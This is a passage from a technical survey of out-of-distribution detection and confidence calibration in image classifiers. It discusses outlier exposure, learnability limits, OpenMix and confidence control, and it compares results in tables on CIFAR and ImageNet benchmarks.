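In a mixture with λ auxiliary outliers for every training example, the probability that x came from the training data, p(in|x), depends only on λ and the density ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x). The table shows the result for K = 10 and λ = 0.5, assuming the class of x would be certain if x came from the training data.

| Density ratio | p(in\|x) | Ideal confidence |
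|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The formula adds the same amount to every class's numerator, so the most probable class doesn't change and an ideal network would lose no accuracy through outlier exposure. This fits the small changes in error rate that Hendrycks and colleagues measured.

The confidence is slightly higher than p(in|x) because the top class also gets a share of the probability spread evenly across the K classes. When the class is certain, Hendrycks and colleagues' rescaling, (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), removes this excess and gives p(in|x).

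That number is the chance of a correct answer only if the deployed classifier receives the same kind of outliers it was trained on, in the proportion set by λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the ideal confidence for the same input, at a density ratio of 1, from 0.70 to 0.55. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to preserve accuracy, not to match an expected proportion of outliers.

The density ratio also explains some of the failures in the experiments, such as the Places365 classifier's failure on unseen types of scene. A photograph of such a scene probably resembles the Places365 images much more than the auxiliary outliers, which mostly showed objects. If so, its density ratio is high and even an ideal network could be confident about it, so more training on the same outliers wouldn't solve the problem.

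### One confidence for two kinds of doubt

A confidence of 0.70 can come from an input that is equally common in both datasets and whose class would otherwise be certain, or from a thoroughly familiar input that belongs to its most likely class only 70% of the time. Even in an ideal network, confidence alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which even the full list of probabilities isn't enough to detect outliers. A classifier identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin shows a national design, and the other side is the same in every country. Half of the training photographs show the common side, and the auxiliary outliers are photographs of poker chips. The ideal output for the common side is an equal probability for every country, because the picture contains no information about the country, and the ideal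 output for a poker chip is the same. No score computed from these probabilities can separate photographs of the common side from photographs of the chips, although the two look completely different.

A network with an extra class for outliers can separate outliers from familiar inputs that are hard to classify, since it assigns the outliers to the extra class and divides its probability for the familiar inputs among the ordinary classes. A binary discriminator, which is trained only to distinguish familiar inputs from outliers, can also separate them. If the out-of-distribution inputs at test time come from the same source as the auxiliary outliers used in training, the best possible score is p(in|x), the probability that an input x is familiar. Outlier exposure combines this probability with the class probabilities and ranks inputs differently.

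Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these scores in practice by training networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with auxiliary outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance, averaged over seven OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 classifier: average | On CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100 classifier: average | On CIFAR-10 images |
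|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Extra class, p(in\|x) | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, largest ordinary class probability | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |
| Energy-based training, energy | 18.6% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% |

On new OpenImages photographs, the extra class behaved as the theory predicts. With p(in|x) as the score, the CIFAR-10 network missed 0.05% of them, compared with 3.5% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 images, however, p(in|x) missed more than an ordinary classifier did. A network can learn to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages without learning much about how CIFAR-10 differs from CIFAR-100. Using the largest ordinary class probability as the score removes most of this disadvantage, because it also reflects the classifier's uncertainty among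 the ordinary classes.

None of these methods improved on ordinary training when a CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images. On average over five settings, outlier exposure and the extra class performed almost equally well, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found that an extra class worked worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all the networks in the table for this comparison, using the same design, and found that the choice of score explained much of the remaining difference.

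In the ideal case, energy-based training produces a network whose energy depends only on p(in|x), the probability that an input x is in-distribution, and whose class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier. The overall level of the logits reflects how unfamiliar the input is, but the softmax discards that level. The network could therefore detect an outlier perfectly from its energy and still report 99% confidence in its answer.

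The same reasoning helps explain why density models such as PixelCNN++ detect outliers poorly. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by their exact density under the training data is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal discriminator between the training data and uniform noise. There is little reason to expect a network that can distinguish photographs from noise to also distinguish unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones.

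### Inputs that neither dataset covers

Where both densities are zero, the loss is zero for every possible output. The formula for q_k becomes 0/0, and the training objective does not determine which output the network gives. That depends on the network's design and on how it extrapolates from patterns learned elsewhere. For a ReLU network, the theorem of Hein and colleagues shows that this extrapolation leads to high confidence far from the training data.

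Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend auxiliary outliers whose distribution covers all possible inputs, so that p(in|x) is defined everywhere. Adding a little uniform noise to the outliers would satisfy this condition mathematically, because p_out(x) would be positive for every possible image, but a real training set would still contain no examples near most of those images. Even the varied photographs used as outliers in the original experiments barely helped the Tiny ImageNet classifier detect one kind of random noise.

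### Limits on learning from familiar data alone

An alternative is to learn what in-distribution inputs look like and reject everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this can work in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call OOD detection learnable if some procedure, given only in-distribution examples, produces detectors whose performance approaches that of the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every combination of in-distribution data and outliers under consideration. The detector must also work for any proportion of outliers, because that proportion can't be learned from the training data.

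A detector cannot separate familiar inputs from outliers without error if the two can overlap. Suppose one kind of image makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of outliers, and everything else is easy to separate. A detector that accepts these images as familiar misclassifies 50% of outliers, while one that rejects them misclassifies 20% of familiar inputs.

| Share of outliers among all inputs | Error if accepted | Error if rejected |
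|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |

Accepting is right in the first row of the table and wrong in the second, but both rows have the same training examples, so more of them would not help.

Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. If α is the share of outliers, the lowest achievable error must equal

(1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on outliers.

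The two lowest errors on the right can come from different detectors. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on outliers, so the right side is zero. In the example, the best single detector has an error of 5% when α is 10%, so the condition fails.

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when outliers don't overlap with the in-distribution data and the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning succeeds. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of two-way classifiers can label in every possible way, and it is finite for neural networks of a fixed size with the usual activation functions. Fang and colleagues also show that for fully connected networks that may face any non-overlapping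 outliers, a suitable network can make detection learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images technically meet this requirement, but there are about 10^7398 possible color images of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels per value. The guarantee applies as the sample grows without limit, so it doesn't show that a detector trained on 50,000 images will work.

Outlier exposure and pre-training alone do not avoid these results. The definition covers any procedure that turns in-distribution examples into a detector, including one that uses a fixed set of auxiliary outliers or pre-trained weights. These additions help when later outliers are related to them, an assumption that the task's own training examples cannot confirm.

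### Ranking instead of deciding

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory from learning to accept or reject inputs to learning to rank them, as measured by AUROC. They found similar limits, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of outliers.

Suppose half of the in-distribution inputs are of type A and half are of type B. If all the outliers are of type A, the best detector ranks A as more suspicious than B and has an AUROC of 75%. If all the outliers are of type B, the same detector has an AUROC of 25%. Ranking B as more suspicious swaps these two figures. In-distribution inputs don't show which type the outliers will be, and a detector that treats both types alike has an AUROC of 50% in either case.

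As with accepting and rejecting, removing the overlap does not make ranking learnable in general. If there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, ranking is learnable when the available detectors include a perfect one for every case. The proof requires that the detectors can rank any chosen input as the most suspicious.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some narrower problems. In one, familiar inputs and outliers together fill a known region, with a density that is nowhere too high or too low. Any part of the region without familiar inputs must then contain outliers, so gaps in the training data help show where outliers lie. Detection is learnable in this case if a family of detectors with limited complexity includes a perfect one.

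Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved an earlier conjecture that OOD detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists and the VC dimension is finite. They used a family of detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. The VC dimension is 1, because no detector in the family can reject two different numbers. If all the outliers are equal to one number that never occurs in the familiar data, a perfect detector exists. But a finite sample leaves infinitely many numbers unseen, and a learner cannot tell which of them is the outlier.

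Garov and Chaudhuri show that when a fraction α of inputs are outliers, no learning method can, without further assumptions, keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where the inlier and outlier distributions do not overlap. With 10% outliers, this bound is 9%, nearly as bad as the 10% error from using no detector and accepting every input.

They also relax the definition of success from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability means that one can state in advance how many examples are enough to reach a given error, whatever the data. With non-uniform learnability, the method still always produces a good detector, but the number of examples needed depends on the data. The table shows which assumptions are enough.

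| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between familiar inputs and outliers | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| A density that changes gradually, for familiar inputs or for outliers | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
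| A convex region, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The simplest detector relies on a minimum gap, meaning that no outlier lies within a distance τ of any familiar input. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as more of the familiar region falls within τ of a training example. This is close to the nearest-neighbor method that Miyai and colleagues recommend for frozen networks.

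But the number of examples needed can be enormous. Covering a square with sides ten times the gap takes about a hundred balls, and covering a cube takes about a thousand. No dataset could cover the equivalent region for images with thousands of pixel values. The method is realistic only if familiar inputs occupy a small part of the space, or if the detector uses a few features that preserve the gap.

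There may be no gap between near OOD inputs and the familiar data. Fang and colleagues warn that some near OOD tasks may involve overlap and therefore be unlearnable. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection can work without a gap if the density of either the outliers or the familiar data changes gradually. They assume Hölder continuity, which means that the densities at two points a distance d apart differ by at most C d^γ, for fixed constants C and γ. If the outliers' density is gradual, it must be low near familiar inputs, because it is zero at those inputs. With C = γ = 1, it is at most 0.1 within a distance of 0.1 of a familiar input, so small balls around the training examples contain few outliers. If the familiar data have the gradual density instead, the detector estimates that density and accepts only the regions where it is high enough.

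If the region of familiar inputs is convex, the natural detector accepts every point in the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex set containing them. The hull lies inside the region, so it contains no outliers. The method fails if most familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disk, because a polygon with its corners on a circle contains no other points of the circle. Requiring the familiar data to have a probability density rules this out, since the edge of a convex region has zero volume.

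Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real datasets and benchmarks have favorable properties of this kind. That is plausible, but anyone relying on these guarantees must know the constants in advance. For example, the ball detector needs a value for τ, and one cannot tell from familiar inputs how close an outlier might be to them.

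## Tests of calibration, error ranking and gradual change

The learnability results are about separating outliers from familiar inputs. A hospital also needs the classifier's confidence to be calibrated, even when some scans show a condition the classifier has no class for.

### Calibration on a mixture with outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this kind of calibration on networks with and without outlier exposure. They held out 5,000 training images each for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 10,000 for Tiny ImageNet. They trained a classifier on the rest, fine-tuned a copy with outlier exposure, and used the held-out images to fit a separate temperature for each network. They describe the test as using equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images and counting every answer to an OOD image as wrong.

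The table gives the RMS calibration error. All four columns include temperature scaling, and two of them add posterior rescaling, a further correction.

| Task | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, rescaled | Outlier exposure | Outlier exposure, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 20.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 17.8% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 14.4% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
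| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 11.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Even without rescaling, outlier exposure cut the error by more than half on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and by more than 40% on the other two tasks. The soft F1 score also improved, from 39.9% to 69.7% on CIFAR-10. But that score is meant for detecting rare, confident mistakes, and mistakes were common in this test because half the inputs had no right answer.

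Among the networks with ordinary training, the better detectors were worse calibrated. The SVHN classifier, the best detector in the main experiment, has the largest calibration error, and the Tiny ImageNet classifier, the worst detector, has the smallest. The two CIFAR classifiers fall in between and follow the same pattern. A likely reason is that an accurate classifier is almost 100% confident about most familiar images, so the answers it gives with 70% confidence come mostly from outliers and are nearly all wrong. Its 70% confidence therefore helps identify outliers but overstates the chance of being right. A less accurate classifier also gives 70% confidence to many familiar images, and its correct answers on those bring its accuracy closer to its stated confidence.

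Posterior rescaling replaces a confidence p with (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes. This lowers the minimum confidence to zero without changing the AUROC. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.10 becomes 0, 0.55 becomes 0.50, and 1 stays at 1. An OOD input cannot be classified correctly, so a score that can reach zero fits it better. Rescaling helps most when a network's confidence on outliers is already close to 1/K, which is why it removes more than a quarter of the remaining error on CIFAR-10 after outlier exposure but less than a tenth before it. With 100 or 200 classes, the minimum confidence is already 1% or 0.5%, so rescaling changes almost nothing.

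Rescaling can make a network's confidence less accurate if most inputs are familiar. When a ten-class network has a confidence of 0.55 on familiar images and is right 55% of the time, rescaling lowers the confidence to 0.50, which is too low. Even for the ideal network that Bitterwolf and colleagues describe, neither the original nor the rescaled confidence exactly matches the chance of a right answer. Suppose an input has a 50% chance of being an outlier and, if it is familiar, a 60% chance of belonging to its most likely class. The chance of a right answer is then 30%. With ten classes, the ideal network's confidence is 35%, because the top class also gets a tenth of the probability that belongs to outliers. Rescaling lowers this to 28%.

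### How the share of outliers changes the result

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar inputs, and its confidence averages 95% on those inputs and 60% on outliers. It is perfectly calibrated on average as long as no outliers arrive. The table shows how outliers affect its calibration.

| Share of outliers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 47.5% | 30 points |
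| 10% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 6 points |
| 1% | 94.65% | 94.05% | 0.6 points |

The same network therefore looks very overconfident in the first row and almost perfectly calibrated in the last. The mixture also affects how much outlier exposure seems to help. Suppose outlier exposure lowers confidence on outliers to 20%, but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs to 93% without changing accuracy on them. With 50% outliers, the overstatement shrinks from 30 points to 9. With 1% outliers, confidence is now 1.8 points below accuracy, a larger gap than before. Refitting the temperature on familiar inputs could remove that shortfall, which may be one reason to combine the two methods.

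Averages also hide a problem that affects individual answers. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.60 to every outlier and to a tenth of familiar inputs, and is right on 60% of those familiar inputs. If 1% of all inputs are outliers, an answer with a confidence of 0.60 is right 54% of the time. If half are outliers, it is right 5% of the time. No fixed correction to 0.60 can be accurate in both cases, so calibration requires an estimate of how common outliers will be. In the ideal case, the weight of λ = 0.5 that Hendrycks and colleagues used for images corresponds to a mixture of one-third auxiliary outliers and two-thirds training examples.

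The published errors are surprisingly small for an even mixture of familiar images and outliers. With temperature scaling alone, the average absolute gap on CIFAR-10 was 12.6 points. In an even mixture, outliers add half of their average confidence to the gap, so if the network was roughly calibrated on familiar images, its average confidence on outliers can't have been much above 25%. That seems inconsistent with the 77% that Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured on random noise for an earlier CIFAR-10 network. With one outlier for every five familiar images, the ratio in the detection tests published alongside these errors, a gap of 12.6 points would correspond to a confidence of about 76% on outliers. Perhaps the calibration tests used that ratio too. The two kinds of training can be compared in either case, because both were tested on the same mixture, but the absolute errors may not describe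 a test in which half the inputs were outliers.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A classifier also makes mistakes on familiar inputs, and in many applications these mistakes are far more common than outliers. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether outlier exposure makes these mistakes easier to detect from the classifier's confidence. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 300K Random Images as the auxiliary outliers and the standard weight of 0.5. They set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of right answers and measured how many wrong answers it accepted. Each entry in the table shows the result without outlier exposure, then with it. The AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

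| Network | CIFAR-10: errors accepted | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: errors accepted | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 43.3% → 46.9% | 90.1% → 90.0% | 65.7% → 71.1% | 84.9% → 83.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 30.2% → 38.8% | 93.1% → 93.1% | 56.6% → 63.0% | 88.5% → 86.4% |
| DenseNet | 38.6% → 45.9% | 93.1% → 91.4% | 62.8% → 70.4% | 86.2% → 84.3% |

Outlier exposure never helped, and on CIFAR-100 it made both measures worse for all three networks, by more than the variation between runs. The CIFAR-10 results are less uniform. The Wide ResNet accepted many more of its errors at this threshold, but its AUROC hardly changed, so the damage depends on where the threshold lies. A threshold that accepts 95% of right answers has to be near the confidence of the least certain ones. If outlier exposure lowers the confidence of those few answers in particular, the threshold drops and more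 errors pass, even though the overall ranking stays about as good.

The ordinary Wide ResNet misclassified about 409 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the threshold accepted about 123 of those errors. If outlier exposure left the number of errors unchanged, the threshold would accept about 159.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated the area under the risk-coverage curve. To do this, they accepted the most confident answers first, computed the error rate among the accepted answers at every acceptance level, and averaged the results. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, this average rose from 4.7% to 5.8%. This measure is closer to what matters to a hospital that accepts confident readings and refers the rest, but it also rises when a network simply makes more mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about confidence than the AUROC.

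### Why detection and error ranking can conflict

Zhu and colleagues offer two connected explanations. They first observed that outlier exposure lowers the network's confidence in its right answers on familiar images, bringing it closer to its confidence in wrong ones. They then compared distances between the network's features, dividing the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between classes. Outlier exposure lowered this ratio, so each class formed a tighter cluster relative to the space between clusters.

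Tight clusters can help with outliers, as they did in Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers, because they leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs. But a misclassified image is a familiar input that has landed in or near the wrong class's cluster. If that cluster shrinks, the image moves closer to the correctly classified ones, and the network loses information about which images were difficult. Zhu and colleagues compare this with label smoothing, which replaces training targets of 100% with slightly lower ones and has a similar effect on features.

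The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Lower confidence on right answers doesn't harm the ranking if confidence on wrong answers falls by a similar amount. Some methods also show the same conflict without retraining the network, so compressed features can't be the cause in these cases. With an ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the energy score accepted 39.1% of errors and ODIN accepted 62.0%, compared with 30.2% for the network's own confidence. The energy score reflects the overall level of the logits, which may show how familiar an image looks but not whether two classes have similar scores.

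The formula of Bitterwolf and colleagues, which combines two kinds of doubt in one confidence, suggests another reason why outlier exposure can worsen error ranking. With λ = 0.5, the ideal confidence is 0.70 for an unusual photograph that can only show a truck but is as common among the auxiliary outliers as in the training data. A typical photograph that shows a cat with probability 75% and a dog with probability 25% gets 0.75 if nothing like it occurs among the outliers. An ideal classifier trained without outlier exposure would give the truck 1.00 and the other photograph 0.75, which is the correct order for finding mistakes. Outlier exposure reverses this order, even with unlimited data and no compression of features.

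### A reject class with blended examples

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, also called OpenMix, changes both the target for outliers and the outliers themselves. It adds a reject class to the K ordinary classes, so the network no longer has to spread its probability evenly over classes that don't fit. It also blends each outlier x′ with a training image x, pixel by pixel:

x̆ = m x + (1 − m) x′.

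The mixing weight m is random and usually lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The target gives m to the class y of the training image and 1 − m to the reject class. An equal blend of a cat and an unrelated picture therefore has a target of 50% cat and 50% reject. The loss is

average of −log p_y(x) + γ × average of −[m log p_y(x̆) + (1 − m) log p_(K+1)(x̆)],

with γ = 1 in the CIFAR experiments. At test time the method ignores the reject class and uses the largest probability among the ordinary classes as the confidence.

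The blends are meant to resemble difficult familiar images more closely than raw outliers do. In ordinary training, nearly every example has a target of 100% for one class, so the network is rarely trained to give lower confidence. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed data, suitable blends increase the density of training examples in previously sparse regions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that confidence in those regions will separate right answers from wrong ones.

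The next table compares the methods on the Wide ResNet. The OOD columns give the average AUROC on six sets of outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10: errors accepted | CIFAR-10: OOD AUROC | CIFAR-100: errors accepted | CIFAR-100: OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 30.2% | 92.3% | 56.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary training, energy | 39.1% | 93.6% | 64.2% | 79.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8% | 98.6% | 63.0% | 90.1% |
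| OpenMix | 22.1% | 96.9% | 55.0% | 84.9% |

OpenMix is the only method here that improves on ordinary training in all four columns, though outlier exposure remains better at detecting outliers. On CIFAR-10, OpenMix also raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%, leaving about 284 errors, and the threshold accepts about 63 errors instead of 123. At the old acceptance rate, it would have accepted about 86 of the 284, so the drop from 123 to 86 comes from making fewer errors and the drop from 86 to 63 comes from better ranking. On CIFAR-100, the share of errors accepted fell by less than two points, not much more than the variation between runs.

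The best evidence for their diagnosis is an experiment that tested the two changes separately. With blended images and a uniform target in place of the reject class, the Wide ResNet accepted 49.7% of its CIFAR-10 errors, far more than with ordinary training. With the reject class and unblended outliers, it accepted 30.1%, about the same as with ordinary training. Only the two changes together brought the share down to 22.1%. The other two networks showed the same pattern, so the uniform target does seem to harm the ranking of errors.

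Outliers may not be needed at all. A training method called FMFP uses none and looks for network weights that could change slightly without raising the loss much. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained with FMFP accepted 25.2% of its errors. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 95.7%, compared with 94.8% for OpenMix. Combining the two methods lowered the share of accepted errors to 18.8% but raised the AUROC only to 95.9%. Zhu and colleagues also found that OpenMix improved on ordinary training when the outliers were random noise, although real photographs worked better. Noise had not helped ordinary outlier exposure, so OpenMix probably benefits from the blending itself as well as from what the outliers depict.

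*Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Suhail, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reject class but requires no dataset of outliers. The class is filled with random noise at first. After each epoch, the method constructs images that the network would assign to each class. Early on these images look like noise, so they go into the reject class for the next round of training. After training on CIFAR-10, the final network sent 88.2% of SVHN images to the reject class but classified only 85.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about ten points below the ordinary networks above.

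This is weak evidence about confidence. Suhail and colleagues give accuracies but no calibration errors and no results for competing methods. They state that, on average, the least confident answer on a familiar input has higher confidence than the most confident mistake on an outlier, but they give no figures. Their uncertainty score measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes, including the reject class. With ten ordinary classes, an input that the network assigns to the reject class with 99% probability gets an uncertainty of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reasonable if the score measures certainty about the decision, but a user who looked only at the score would see almost no uncertainty about an input that has no right class.

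### Tying confidence to accuracy

If outlier exposure lowers confidence on familiar inputs, one possible response is to hold that confidence in place during training. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with the loss

average of −log p_y(x) + λ_1 (A − average confidence on training images)² + λ_2 × sum over outliers and classes of |1/K − p_k(x′)|.

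Here A is the network's accuracy on the training images. They first train the network in the usual way, record A, and then fine-tune with the full loss. The second term penalizes any difference between average confidence and A.

The third term replaces the cross-entropy of ordinary outlier exposure with absolute differences, which penalize very small probabilities less heavily. If the network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of nine others, the penalty before weighting is 1.62. If it instead gives 0.496 to each of two classes and 0.001 to each of the other eight, the penalty falls slightly, to 1.58, while the cross-entropy rises.

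The results on outliers were better than those of Hendrycks and colleagues. False alarms at 95% detection fell from 9.5% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100. For the film-review classifier, false alarms at 90% detection fell from 27.3% to 17.9%. AUROC also rose from 75.7% to 78.7% on the difficult test of a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images. The image networks had more fine-tuning than those in the original experiments, 15 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 30 for CIFAR-100 instead of 10, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

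Papadopoulos and colleagues also added the two terms one at a time.

| Training | CIFAR-10: false alarms / AUROC | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: false alarms / AUROC | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.9% / 89.3% | 94.7% | 62.7% / 73.1% | 75.7% |
| Outlier term only | 8.9% / 96.7% | 92.7% | 26.8% / 91.6% | 71.3% |
| Outlier and confidence terms | 6.6% / 98.4% | 93.9% | 28.9% / 91.8% | 73.1% |

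The outlier term accounts for most of the improvement in detection, while the confidence term recovers part of the accuracy lost by adding the outlier term. On CIFAR-100 the confidence term slightly increases false alarms. With both terms, the classifier still makes about 11% more errors on CIFAR-100 than with ordinary training, though Papadopoulos and colleagues call the remaining loss of accuracy insignificant. The original form of outlier exposure raised the CIFAR-10 error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

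Confidence control differs from calibration. Its target A is accuracy on the training images, which can be close to 100% for a network that classifies 73% of new images correctly, so pulling confidence toward A could encourage overconfidence. The term also constrains only average confidence. If A is 80%, a network with 80% confidence on every training image satisfies it as well as one with 100% confidence on half of them and 60% on the rest, regardless of which answers are right. Confidence control might therefore restore the level of confidence on familiar inputs without restoring the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which the experiments of Zhu and colleagues measure.

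### Calibration and detection side by side

A better test would measure both calibration on familiar inputs and OOD detection in the same networks. Ray (2026) does this for several methods in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, with CIFAR-10 as the task. The outliers are SVHN images, images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes and random noise.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Average OOD AUROC |
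|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.1% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 87.1% | 1.5% | 86.8% |
| Average of five networks | 95.3% | 2.1% | 88.3% |
| Mixture of experts | 88.4% | 1.8% | 70.5% |
| Evidential network | 82.0% | 19.4% | 85.8% |

Ray calculates calibration from the class probabilities but detects outliers with a different score for each method, so the two qualities may be more closely related than they appear in these two columns. The evidential network, which outputs an amount of evidence for each class, is badly calibrated but detects outliers nearly as well as the ordinary network. The mixture of experts, a network that divides its work among several small classifiers, is well calibrated but detects outliers poorly when the score is how evenly it divides its work. Its own confidence might be a much better detector.

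Only the first two rows use confidence for both measurements. Temperature scaling removed a third of the calibration error on familiar images and raised the AUROC by less than 0.2 points. This agrees with the earlier evidence that calibration on familiar images reveals little about outliers. However, the ordinary network is a weak starting point, since its accuracy is 87% and the five averaged networks of the same design reach 95%.

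Ray also proposes a new detector, which combines distances between features with the spread of the class probabilities. Its average AUROC across three test sets is 94.8%, but two of those sets contain new examples of the same kinds of data its final component was trained on, SVHN images and random noise. On the CIFAR-100 images, which it was not trained on, the AUROC is 90.8%, compared with 87.8% for the five averaged networks. These figures come from a single training run.

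The title refers to a further finding that a loss term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster lowers the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This goes against the idea that tighter clusters help with outliers. Zhu and colleagues argue that clusters can be too tight or too loose for either purpose, which allows for such a result, but they give no way to predict the limits. The drop is also not much larger than the standard deviation between runs of the tight-cluster version, which was 0.9 points. Ray also mistakenly describes the effect of leaving SVHN out of the detector's training as a decline, although the average AUROC rises from 93.66% to 93.77%.

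### Confidence under gradual change

Covariate shift is often gradual, as when a camera lens gets dirty or the weather changes, and confidence should then fall only as much as accuracy does. Zhu and colleagues tested error ranking under such changes on copies of the CIFAR test images damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur and weather effects, at five strengths. The table gives the AUROC for separating a ResNet-110's right answers from its wrong ones on CIFAR-10.

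| Training | Undamaged images | Average over all five strengths | Strongest damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 79.9% | 73.3% |
| OpenMix | 92.1% | 85.0% | 80.4% |

Confidence therefore becomes a worse guide to mistakes as mistakes become more common. Averaged over all the damaged images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 72.3%, and the share of errors accepted rose from 43.3% to 70.2%. OpenMix slowed the decline in ranking, and its accuracy fell only to 82.0%, possibly in part because a blend of two pictures looks somewhat like a damaged photograph, so the network had practice with similar images.

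A deployed system may do worse than even these figures. The share of errors accepted is calculated with a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers on the damaged images, and finding that threshold requires the images' labels. A deployed system would normally keep the threshold chosen on undamaged images, which rejects many more right answers than planned if confidence falls with damage and accepts more errors if confidence stays high.

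An AUROC also doesn't measure whether confidence falls at the same rate as accuracy. Confidence may not fall fast enough, as with the satellite-image model from the pre-training experiments, which stayed badly calibrated under cloud. Outlier exposure could cause the opposite problem by lowering confidence too far. In the ideal case, confidence depends partly on the density ratio, which fog can change without hiding what the photograph shows. Suppose a ten-class network is right on 85% of foggy photographs, and fog makes them equally common in the training and outlier datasets. With λ = 0.5, the ideal confidence is 60%, so a hospital or a car that accepts only answers above 80% confidence would reject all of the network's answers on these photographs, although most would be right.

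## Larger benchmarks and the dispute over what uncertainty measures

Most of the outlier exposure results so far come from 32 × 32 pixel photographs, and many of the test outliers looked nothing like the training data. In 2023 three groups of researchers published larger or cleaner tests, on which many detectors lost their advantage over plain confidence. In 2025 a fourth group argued that these detectors are flawed however they are tested, because a classifier's uncertainty doesn't measure whether an input is unfamiliar.

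### Tests that were too easy

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, reviewed the test sets of more than a hundred papers and found little agreement among them. Most of the outliers in the literature were far OOD. Some test sets used shrunken copies of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that contain obvious artifacts, so a detector can succeed by recognizing the artifacts. This may explain why outlier exposure missed none of the resized LSUN images in Shen and colleagues' comparison.

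Some researchers had also used the test outliers to choose their detectors' settings. In the first version of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark from 2022, the training outliers and test outliers had classes in common, which turned part of the test into ordinary classification.

OpenOOD version 1.5 uses separate outliers for training, choosing settings and testing. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNet-200. The near outliers for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near outliers are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet classes, and the smaller NINCO. The far ones are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs.

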